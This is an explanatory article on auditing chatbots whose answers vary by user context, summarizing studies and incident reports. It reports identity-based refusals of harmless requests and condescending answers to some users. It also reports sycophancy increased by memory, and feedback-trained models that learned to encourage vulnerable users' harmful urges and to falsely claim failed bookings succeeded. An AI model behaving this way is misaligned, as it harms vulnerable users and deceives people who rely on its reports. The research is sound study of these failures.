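Different contexts matter only if they lead to different answers. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared the answers real users got with answers to stateless queries. The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each participant logged in to their own account, pasted 13 prompts into separate new chats and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the prompts through the API, at temperature 1, to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

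Nine prompts asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, restaurants, credit cards and college majors. The study measured variety in three ways over 100 answers from each group. It counted the different items, calculated how often the five most popular ones appeared, and computed the entropy

*H* = −Σ *q*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ

where *q*ᵢ is the share of all recommendations that went to item *i*. The entropy is 1.61 if all 100 answers list the same five items and 6.21 if all 500 items are different. Real users got more varied answers than stateless queries did on all nine prompts and all three measures.

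The clearest example is a prompt that asked for companies the user might like. Stateless queries produced Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%. Among real users, the figures were 35% and 37%. A researcher using only stateless queries would conclude that the model recommends Tesla to nearly everyone, when only about a third of users got that suggestion.

Users may want varied recommendations, but the other four prompts had correct answers that did not depend on who was asking. Two came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and two from ETHICS, a test of simple moral judgments. One MMLU question was about how blood pressure in a capillary in the neck compares with that in the knee. Real users again got a wider spread of answers on the MMLU questions, and on one question the answers they got included all four options. The researchers picked these questions because stateless answers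 to them already varied, so this result does not show how often context changes the answer to a typical factual question.

### Simulated users

Wang, Ho and Koyejo also tried to imitate real users by adding text to API requests. They call these simulated users *sock puppets*, a term from audits of online platforms, and built them in three ways:

- *History* placed a randomly chosen conversation from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, before the question.
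- *RAG*, short for retrieval-augmented generation, chose the WildChat conversations most similar to the question.
- *Profile* gave the model a description of an invented person, for example a retiree with eight grandchildren.

On the recommendation prompts, History and RAG produced less variety than real users got. Profile tended to produce more, perhaps because it gives the model direct information about who is asking, while a real account may hold little or no relevant information. Simulated users could also match real users in the amount of variety without getting the same answers.

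The researchers then used ten History users and ten Profile users to see how far a benchmark score could move. They ran 514 MMLU questions with each user and compared the scores with those from ten stateless runs. Scores varied more across simulated users than across stateless runs. The spread was comparable to the 3.7 points between the first and fifth models on HELM Lite, a public ranking where the top two were only 0.6 points apart. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with every simulated user than in any stateless run. Since History adds a stranger's conversation unrelated to the test, some of this loss may come from distraction rather than adaptation to a user.

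On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave History users at least one answer that had not appeared in the ten stateless runs. For Profile users, the figure was 13%. Gemini's figures were 25% and 22%. Interpreting these percentages requires a *noise baseline*, a measure of how much answers differ when nothing relevant has changed. If an option has a 5% chance of appearing in each run, there is a 24% chance that it will be absent from one set of ten runs and appear in the next ten. A second set of ten stateless runs would have shown how many of the new answers were due to chance.

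### What the field study cannot attribute to personalization

The difference between 93% and 35% for Tesla may have several causes. Real users had their own memories and instructions, and their locations and subscriptions varied. They also used a chat product with a hidden system prompt and its own sampling settings, which the stateless queries lacked. Any of these could have changed the recommendations. For example, a different system prompt could have made Tesla less common for everyone, even without personalization.

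The procedure may also have affected the result. The survey asked ChatGPT users to turn memory on and invited them to fill in custom instructions, so personalization may have been stronger than in ordinary use. Of the 1,606 people who started, 800 finished, and some dropped out because they did not want to log in to a chatbot. The researchers checked 50 of the shared links that participants submitted. Of the 32 they could use, four showed earlier conversation in a chat that should have been new, which would add variation.

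GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are also much weaker than current models, and chatbots now draw on more context than they did in 2025. A better model might be less affected by irrelevant text, but it might also use more of the information it has about a user. The size of the effect in today's products is therefore uncertain.

### Chat products with personalization off

Wang, Baumann and colleagues compared APIs with chat products on nine benchmarks, which helps to show how much the product itself affects answers. They switched off personalization and, where possible, tools. Each trial used a fresh browser profile, and the software sent matching requests to the API and the chat product within seconds of each other, so a model update was unlikely to explain any difference.

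On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat product (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6), and agreement between runs differed by 2.1 points. All seven systems were less accurate in the chat product, with gaps ranging from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 points for GPT 5.4 Thinking.

Some of the differences behind these averages are much larger. One benchmark uses posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, and pairs each with a version in which the moral situation is reversed. A model that sides with the poster both times is probably just being agreeable. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 27% of pairs through the API and 56% in the chat product. In other cases the chat product did better. GPT 5.3 Instant scored three points higher there than through the API on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text.

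Wang, Baumann and colleagues then tried to reproduce the chat products' results by changing the API settings. Adding system prompts had brought the API's consistency close to that of the chat products, but it barely affected accuracy. The average size of the accuracy gap, regardless of direction, fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changes to temperature and to a related sampling setting did not significantly affect accuracy in any of eight tests, and changing how much the model reasoned did so in only one of eight. An auditor therefore cannot count on making an API match the chat product by adjusting the settings the provider exposes.

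The cause of the remaining gap is unknown. The providers may have served slightly different models under matching names, and the study could not check this. Because the gap existed with personalization off, a difference between an API and a chat product is not enough to establish personalization.

The researchers also rotated the trials among several accounts and found no significant differences between them. This suggests that the choice of account has little effect on average, but they tested only three to five accounts per provider, all new and set up alike. If a fault affected one account in ten, a random sample of five would include no affected account 59% of the time.

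### Separating chance from differences between users

A single answer from each user cannot show whether a fault is random or tied to particular people. Let *X* be 1 if an answer is bad and 0 if it is not, and let *p*ᵤ be the probability that user *u* gets a bad answer to a certain question. The variance of *X*, a standard measure of how much it varies, splits into two parts:

Var(*X*) = E[*p*ᵤ(1 − *p*ᵤ)] + Var(*p*ᵤ)

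Here E means the average over all users. The first term is the *within-user* part and measures how much one person's answers vary when they ask repeatedly. The second is the *between-user* part and measures how much the probability of a bad answer differs from person to person. The second term is zero if every user faces the same risk, and the first is zero if each user either always or never gets a bad answer.

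If *m* is the average rate, the first term equals *m* − E[*p*ᵤ²] and the second equals E[*p*ᵤ²] − *m*². Their sum is always *m*(1 − *m*), which depends only on *m*, so we can't work out from *m* alone how the sum is split between the two terms.

In a hypothetical world A, every user gets a bad answer 5% of the time. In world B, a tenth of users get one 50% of the time and the rest never do. The table gives expected numbers for a test with 1,000 users.

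| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Within-user variance | 0.0475 | 0.0250 |
| Between-user variance | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Total variance | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Bad answers if each user asks once | 50 | 50 |
| If each user asks twice: users with two bad answers | 2.5 | 25 |
| Users with one bad answer | 95 | 50 |
| Users with no bad answers | 902.5 | 925 |

Suppose that in world A every user has a 5% chance of a bad answer each time they ask, while in world B a tenth of users have a 50% chance and the rest have none. If each user asks once, the two worlds look the same, because 5% of answers are bad in both. Asking the same users again reveals the difference. Among users whose first answer was bad, 5% get a second bad answer in world A and 50% do in world B. Asking a different, randomly chosen user doesn't help, because that person has a 5% chance of a bad answer in both worlds. Comparing answers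 across users can therefore make a severe fault that affects a tenth of users look like a mild one that affects everyone.

Such a test lets us estimate the between-user variance, which is the share of users with two bad answers minus the square of the overall rate of bad answers. In world B, this is 0.025 − 0.05², or 0.0225. Smaller tests can also help tell the two worlds apart. If 100 users each ask twice, the chance that at least two of them get two bad answers is about 3% in world A and 72% in world B.

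A user with a complaint can apply the same idea by asking the question ten more times from the same account. In world A, the user has a 40% chance of seeing the fault at least once more. In world B, an affected user will almost certainly see it again, five times on average.

The Tesla result could mean that every user had a 35% chance of seeing Tesla, or that 35% of users were certain to see it and the rest never would. Wang, Ho and Koyejo collected only one answer to each prompt from each person, so their data can't be used to tell which of these was true, or whether the truth was somewhere in between.

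The comparison by Wang, Baumann and colleagues includes repeated runs, but with personalization off. Two runs disagreed 5.2% of the time in the chat products and 3.1% through the API. When an answer can only be right or wrong, the chance of disagreement is twice the variance within a question, so the variances are about 0.026 and 0.016. These figures are a useful noise baseline for short factual questions, but they don't measure how much variation user context would add.

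To separate differences between users from random variation in a personalized product, a study would need real users to ask each question at least twice, in separate chats. The first chat must not change the user's saved memories, or the second will start from a different context. ChatGPT's temporary chats suit this because they can use existing memories without adding new ones.

Even then, the between-user part would include differences in location, subscription and test group. To isolate personalization, the same users could ask the question twice more with their context switched off. If the between-user part disappears, user context was probably the cause, but if it remains, some other difference between the accounts is more likely.

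Detecting rare faults requires far larger samples. Suppose that 1% of users get a bad answer 10% of the time and nobody else does. Among 1,000 users who each ask twice, the expected number who get two bad answers is 0.1, so finding one would take about 10,000 users on average. More repeats per user would help, but few volunteers will paste the same question into a chatbot dozens of times.

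## Misbehavior that depends on who is asking

Finding a rare fault among real users can take thousands of volunteers, so most researchers instead give a model some context about a real or invented person and compare its answer with the one it gives when that context is missing or different. Two runs that differ in only one feature of the context form a *counterfactual pair*. These comparisons can show that a certain kind of context makes answers worse, but not how many people have that kind of context.

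### Flattery and the user's history

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to everyday use. The researchers asked 38 students at American colleges to spend two weeks taking their usual chatbot questions to a site running GPT 4.1 Mini. The students sent 90 queries each on average, and the researchers then used these conversations as context for new questions to five models.

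Jain and colleagues distinguish two kinds of sycophancy. *Agreement sycophancy* is excessive agreement or flattery. *Perspective sycophancy* is presenting information from the user's point of view, with or without openly endorsing it.

The researchers measured agreement sycophancy with ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum readers had decided that each poster was in the wrong. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the stories so that any student could plausibly have told them, ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human readers about 81.5% of the time.

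Each model answered without context, with a student's full conversations, and with a *memory profile*, a summary of those conversations like the ones chatbots store. The changes in the table are regression estimates in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
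| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Some of this increase may not come from tailoring answers to the user. When the researchers gave the models unrelated conversations with no personal details, agreement sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The students' gender and politics made no significant difference. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may have had more effect than the profiles. If so, everyone who has memory switched on may be flattered to a similar degree. Users could discover this by comparing answers, but a stateless benchmark would miss it.

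The results on perspective sycophancy look more like tailoring. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained policies on US political topics with and without a student's conversations as context, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. Context made no significant difference on average, but the match was closer when the model could infer the student's politics. Ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 higher for GPT 4.1 Mini when the model understood the student's politics very accurately than when it had no understanding of them.

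The students rated the two explanations differently in 48% of pairs, but without a noise baseline it is unclear how much of this was chance.

The study by Jain and colleagues used a small and unusual sample of 38 students, with only two weeks of history. The researchers also had to build their own memory profiles because companies do not offer their products' memory through the API. They found no effect for GPT 5.1, which is encouraging, but a sample this small could miss a modest effect.

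### Advisers and debating partners

The effect of personal details also depends on what the user wants from the model. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on five main datasets. They created 500 invented users with random combinations of traits such as age, education and personality. GPT-4o-mini then compared answers written with and without a user description. If the description had no effect, each version would win half the comparisons.

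When users asked for personal advice, the personalized answer was more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27%, so the models questioned that view more often when they had personal details. When a user disagreed with a position the model had taken in a debate, the personalized reply was more open to the user's opinion in 73% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl suggest that a model acting as an adviser uses personal details to diagnose the problem, while one acting as a peer uses them to find common ground. Personalization did not systematically increase sycophancy on factual questions.

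These percentages show how often one answer beat another, but not by how much. A single kind sentence could be enough to win a comparison on validation.

The study also used posts from the Reddit forum, again choosing cases where the poster was at fault. The models became more validating but were no more likely to excuse the user, which seems to conflict with the results for memory profiles. The results may differ because Kelley and Riedl never told the models to use the personal details, whereas Jain and colleagues did. If so, the provider's hidden instructions matter more than the user's personal details.

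One result from the debates fits the strict meaning of tailored sycophancy, because the model adjusted to the particular person and not only to the presence of personal information. The odds of getting the more open reply were about 1.8 times as high for invented users whose descriptions suggested that they wanted validation.

### What memory leaves out

A short stored memory of a conversation can cause more sycophancy than the full conversation. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception. They stored these in Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three systems that developers use to give chatbots a memory, and then asked a question on which the misconception would lead to the wrong answer. They counted how many questions a model had answered correctly without context but now got wrong by following the user's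 misconception.

| Context given to GPT-5.2 | Moral questions | Science and medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Full conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

The first row is a noise baseline, and the memory systems are far above it on moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. The test used stories where people largely agree on the right thing to do.

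Mem0 added only about 47 tokens to each moral question. Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the problem to what such a summary omits, since it can keep the user's opinion and drop the assistant's objection. Mem0's rate fell only from 43.7% to 42.1% when the simulated assistant had criticized the misconception instead of supporting it, but it fell to 6.9% when the user had also admitted the mistake. For example, a chatbot might warn the woman with the bakery about the rent in May, but by June its memory might contain only that she is confident about her plan.

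Stored beliefs can affect factual answers too. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, put a false memory before factual questions, such as that the user's school taught that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy dropped from 56.1% to 40.2%, and its rate of sycophantic answers rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. The effect may be larger than in the science questions above because the model was often wrong even without the false memory, and a hint probably influences an uncertain answer more.

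Both tests deliberately plant a relevant mistake in a memory, so they measure what happens when one is present. Real memories may contain such mistakes much less often.

### Refusals that follow identity

*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) reports early evidence of selective refusal in GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. Each test chat opened with an invented user's introduction, followed by a sensitive request. When asked to argue for conservative positions, GPT-3.5 refused conservative users 44% of the time and liberal users 76% of the time. For liberal positions, it refused conservatives 68% of the time and liberals 40%. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the study kept only requests that the model refused for some users and granted to others.

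GPT-3.5 also refused women more often than men when they asked for prohibited information, such as how people cheat on tests. This result is weaker than the political one because Li and colleagues found that two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group could produce significantly different refusal rates on such requests. The particular introductions used may therefore explain part of the gap between groups. On political requests, refusal rates did not differ significantly between two sets for the same group.

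The title refers to the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team whose fans received more refusals than fans of most other teams. GPT-3.5 tended to treat fans of teams with conservative followings like conservatives (a correlation of 0.42). Few auditors would think to test for this by varying which football team a user supports.

Later work points the same way. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that models refused harmless tasks in 14.68% of cases when the prompt included a persona from a particular social group, much more often than without one. With a Black persona, some models never refused and others refused 40% of the time. This evidence is less direct because a persona prompt can ask a model to speak as a member of a group rather than tell it about the user.

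*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes a case in which Llama 3 8B declined to respond to the statement "Judaism is my heritage and my identity", citing discrimination. That model dates from 2024, and the audit found that disparities between groups were often larger in small or regionally specialized models than in leading ones. Identity probably still affects refusals in some models, but these results do not show how often a current commercial chatbot refuses one user a request that it grants another.

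### Worse answers for some users

A model can also give some users worse answers than others. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on questions about science and common misconceptions. It found that models were less accurate when a short biography described the user as having little education or as a non-native speaker of English. Claude Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the biography described a foreigner with little education, compared with 3.61% with no biography. It answered some of the same questions correctly for other users. In 43.74% of its refusals to less educated users, the researchers found condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English. GPT-4 almost never refused anyone, and its accuracy on the science questions did not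 fall significantly.

Some of those biographies were caricatures, but a user's writing alone can give similar clues. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) rewrote real requests for writing help into 190,911 versions of varying English fluency. Across 34 open-weight models, the least fluent requests got substantially worse answers than the most fluent. The models reproduced weaknesses in vocabulary and organization, though not spelling mistakes, so people who ask for help because they write poorly may get text with some of the same weaknesses.

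The quality of an answer also depends on the language of the question. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) compared ten answers per question in each of several languages and found that those in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To rule out a biased judge, the researchers translated English answers into Hindi and Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher.

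Equal average scores can hide such differences. On Iranian doctoral entrance exams in engineering, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about equally well in Persian and English, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026). Yet the models answered up to a fifth of the questions correctly in only one of the two languages. Each model answered only once in each language, so some of these differences must be due to chance. In the tests by Wang, Baumann and colleagues, two runs of the same question disagreed 3% to 5% of the time, and the exam questions were probably harder, which may have made chance differences more common.

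### Chatbots and vulnerable users

The harm from a bad answer also depends on who receives it. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, simulated users with five psychological vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment. They combined each vulnerability with each of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky, to create 30 profiles.

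Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and tried to draw unsafe behavior out of nine chatbots in conversations of up to ten turns. Each combination of profile and chatbot ran three times, for 810 conversations in total. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 for no concern to 10 for clearly harmful behavior.

Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. But even users with OCD got worse responses when they sought emotional dependence on the chatbot or help with a risky plan. The chatbots behaved significantly better with simulated users who had the same six aims but were psychologically healthy. A healthy friend who tests the chatbot for safety may therefore get a reassuring result that does not apply to the person at risk.

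The user's profile affected some chatbots more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe with nearly everyone, averaging a score of 1.02, while the next best, GPT-5, averaged 3.02. GPT-5, GPT-4o and the Gemini models were more sensitive to the profile. The two Grok models behaved much like the others with users who had OCD but far worse with users who had mania, so a ranking based on users with one condition could mislead users with another.

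These combinations mattered less than the choice of chatbot. The paper's test statistics imply that differences between chatbots explain more than five times as much of the variation in scores as the interaction between chatbot and vulnerability. About three quarters of the variation was between combinations of profile and chatbot, and the rest was between repeats of the same combination.

The audit may have favored Claude because Claude models played the user and the judge. When GPT-5 played both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.9, still the lowest. Clinicians' ratings of single turns correlated only moderately with the automatic ones (0.49), though two clinicians agreed with each other even less (0.41). The simulated users were looking for failures, so the scores don't estimate how often real patients come to harm. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the models through the API, without the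 memory a product might add.

### How training can single people out

Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings. Ratings from users are attractive because they are free and reflect what customers like. But a model may have a lot of information about the user rating its answer, whereas it usually has none about a paid rater.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how training on user feedback can change a model's behavior. In one experiment, simulated users told Llama 3 8B about a harmful urge, such as returning to drug use. Most gave a thumbs-up to sound advice, but a few gave it to encouragement to act on the urge. Over several rounds, the researchers collected ratings and trained the model to produce more of the answers that users approved of. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement,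 the model learned to recognize those users and encourage them to act on the urge, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose ordinary users approve of sound advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 20% of the time, and for vulnerable users the figures are reversed. If 2% of users are vulnerable, three possible models would get these ratings:

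| Behavior of the model | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 78.8% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 21.2% |
| Encouragement for vulnerable users only | 80.0% |

Training favors the last model if anything in the conversation reveals who is vulnerable. The provider would see approval rise by 1.2 points and might take this for an improvement.

Standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks did not reveal the problem. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original, presumably because the benchmarks lacked the cues that set off the harmful behavior. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce that behavior. Using another model to filter out harmful examples helped in some cases, but in a ticket-booking task, the trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

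Language models generated the ratings from these artificial users, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or independent. Williams and colleagues found, however, that the effect did not depend on that cue. The models tested were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce such targeting, but not that it has happened in a product.

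Meta has since trained a model on feedback from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model to predict which answers would get a heart emoji, then used its predictions as one of three training goals, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them, but it was also more "bubbly" and scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Training too hard for hearts could produce repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The predictor also sometimes penalized justified refusals, because people seldom react to a refusal with a heart. These changes affected the model's behavior in general, so they are not evidence that it singled out vulnerable users.

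Real users sometimes reward answers that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched a sample of 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. The incentive that Williams and colleagues simulated therefore exists, but *Who's in Charge?* does not show that Claude learned to exploit it.

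### Whether affected users can notice

Misbehavior that affects only some users could plausibly go unnoticed. The affected users do not see the answers other people get, and they may like their own. People who get good answers never see the bad ones, so they cannot correct them. If an affected user complains, everyone else's good answers look like evidence that the complaint is wrong.

The first premise holds only until the user looks for a second opinion. The woman with the bakery could paste her plan into a chat with memory off, try another company's chatbot or ask an accountant, but an encouraging answer gives her no reason to. The tenant who was refused a letter has a reason to check, but turning memory off may not help him, since his English could still suggest that he is an immigrant. If the chatbot refused again, he might wrongly conclude that the refusal had nothing to do with who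 he is.

There is good evidence that people like flattering answers, at least up to a point. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher and trusted the model more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an objective chatbot an average of 3.66 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. But *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) reports that trust rose with the amount of validation, then fell when there was too much. Moderate flattery is therefore most likely to escape notice, and a model that knows the user may be better at keeping it moderate.

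Some users are happy with a chatbot's response at first but change their minds later. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and many soon regretted it. In a similar number of cases, people acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, and most of them kept those beliefs. Users dislike refusals and poor answers from the start, but may take them for the chatbot's normal behavior.

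As for the third premise, people besides those who get good answers might step in. Relatives see what happens to a person, and journalists can read the full chat history. Jain and colleagues cite two cases that *The New York Times* reported in 2025. In one, a man became convinced over 300 hours of conversation that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. In the other, ChatGPT told a psychiatric patient that he could fly from a 19-story building if he believed hard enough. Such cases attract attention because they are extreme, but if the bakery closes after a year, it will look like any other failed business.

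Some models show little of this behavior. Context did not significantly change GPT 5.1's sycophancy, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe with almost every simulated patient. But GPT 5.1's answers were not necessarily good, since it excused users who were in the wrong 41% of the time even without context. Good results on one test also may not carry over to another. The slightly newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both gave in to the user's mistaken view on about 40% of moral questions when Mem0 supplied that view.

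Unlike everyone else, researchers can see both answers in a counterfactual pair. But they find only the differences they think to test, and the number of combinations grows quickly as traits are added. Adding just five yes-or-no traits to the mental-health audit, such as whether the user is a native speaker, would have increased its 30 profiles to 960 and its 810 conversations to 25,920.

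## What user reports and shared transcripts can prove

Users have combinations of traits and circumstances that researchers have not thought to test, and their complaints have exposed faults that providers' own tests missed. A genuine transcript proves that a chatbot gave a certain answer at least once. It seldom shows how often the answer occurs, what causes it or who else gets it, which is most of what a provider needs to know to fix the fault.

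### Three incidents

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, and by the next day everyone using that model in ChatGPT had it. The update made the model flatter people, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company monitored early feedback over the weekend and changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

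Before release, automatic test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI suspects that several changes together caused the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

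Williams and colleagues had shown in simulations that training on such ratings can teach a model to single out a few susceptible users. The GPT-4o update flattered people in general, which made complaints much easier to confirm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that ChatGPT had a single default personality for 500 million weekly users. Anyone who doubted a complaint could therefore ask ChatGPT for an opinion and have a good chance of getting the same flattery. If the update had flattered only susceptible users, few strangers could have confirmed the complaints. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

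A few months later, three bugs affected only part of Anthropic's traffic, according to the company's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer conversations. From August 25, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third bug, from about the same date, sometimes removed the most probable token from the candidates before the software drew one. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers made the routing error more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

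The routing was also "sticky", so once a message had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually went there too. Suppose that 0.8% of messages are misrouted and every conversation has 20 messages. If each message were routed independently, about 15% of conversations would contain a misrouted message, and most of those would contain only one. With perfectly sticky routing, every message would be misrouted in 0.8% of conversations, and none would be in the rest. A user who asked again in the same conversation would then seem to confirm the fault, while a colleague who tried the same question would seem to refute it. Both might suspect personalization, although the fault did not depend on who was asking.

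InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying the bugs produced "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". Complaints rose on August 29, but nobody immediately linked them to a server change made that day, and Anthropic had no good way to connect online complaints with recent changes. Privacy controls also limited the investigation. Anthropic, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), explains that its engineers have restricted access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. As a result, the engineers often could not look at the answers people were complaining about.

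Users were right that quality had dropped, but many were wrong about the cause. According to the technology news site The Decoder, some speculated that Anthropic was throttling its models or had quietly replaced them. Anthropic denies that it ever lowers quality because of demand. The users' transcripts could not show the cause, because a degraded answer looks the same whether it results from a bug or a decision.

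The third incident involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the incident to three changes made in March and April 2026. On March 4, the company lowered the default effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons, from high to medium. On March 26, it tried to save computation by deleting the model's old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The deletion was supposed to happen once, but a bug repeated it on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had chosen its approach. On April 16, the company added a system prompt instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls.

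The deletion bug was especially hard to confirm. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a skeptic who naturally repeated the task in a new session would not have seen it. Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company. The API was unaffected, so an outside auditor who tested the models there would not have found the bug.

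The word limit had a smaller effect, a 3% drop in one of Anthropic's broader tests. If that was a drop from 70% to 67% of tasks solved, a user would need to run about 3,800 tasks with each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Anthropic found the problem by removing lines from the system prompt and measuring what changed, which outsiders could not do with the live product.

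Anthropic writes that the early complaints were "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback". Many customers were unsympathetic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that some users felt "gaslit" and that the company's first statements implied users were largely to blame. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open with users.

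| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Claude, August–September 2025 | Claude Code, March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who got the fault | Users of GPT-4o in ChatGPT generally | Parts of the traffic, depending on model, server and date | Users of certain models, settings and sessions |
| How it looked from outside | One recognizable problem, flattery | Different symptoms at different rates | A broad but inconsistent decline |
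| Time from start to remedy | 4 days until the rollback began | 30 days until the first routing fix, 44 until the last rollout | 47 days from the first change to the last reversal, including 15 for the deletion bug |

In these cases, the company took longer when the fault was spread more unevenly, but three incidents this different only suggest a pattern and do not prove it. Flattery is visible in a single answer, while slightly worse code may not be, and OpenAI had an obvious cause to investigate because it had just released an update. Anthropic announced the change in default effort to users at the time, so it spent the 34 days before reversing the change deciding that it was a mistake, as well as finding the cause of complaints. The table also includes only faults that companies eventually diagnosed and chose to describe, so it would omit any fault too scattered for anyone to diagnose.

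### What each kind of record contains

Users can document a bad answer with a screenshot, a share link or an export of their account. Providers may also have a log of the request. These records differ in how much of the model's input they preserve.

| Record | Conversation | User context | System prompt | Model version | Settings and seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The part on the screen | No | No | A product or model name at most | Rarely any settings, no seed |
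| Share link | Usually the whole chat up to the moment of sharing | No | No | Sometimes a model name | No |
| Full export | All saved chats | Some, such as notes the chatbot saved during a chat | No | Often a model name | Few settings, no seed |
| Provider log | Yes, for as long as the provider keeps it | Yes, if the log holds the full request | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Settings, and the seed if the provider records it |

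A share link opens a copy of the chat on the provider's site, so other people can check whether earlier messages influenced the answer. In the field study by Wang, Ho and Koyejo, these links showed that some participants had not started a new chat as instructed. A data export covers a longer period and can show when the chatbot saved a note about the user, but it may not show whether the software added that note to a particular question later.

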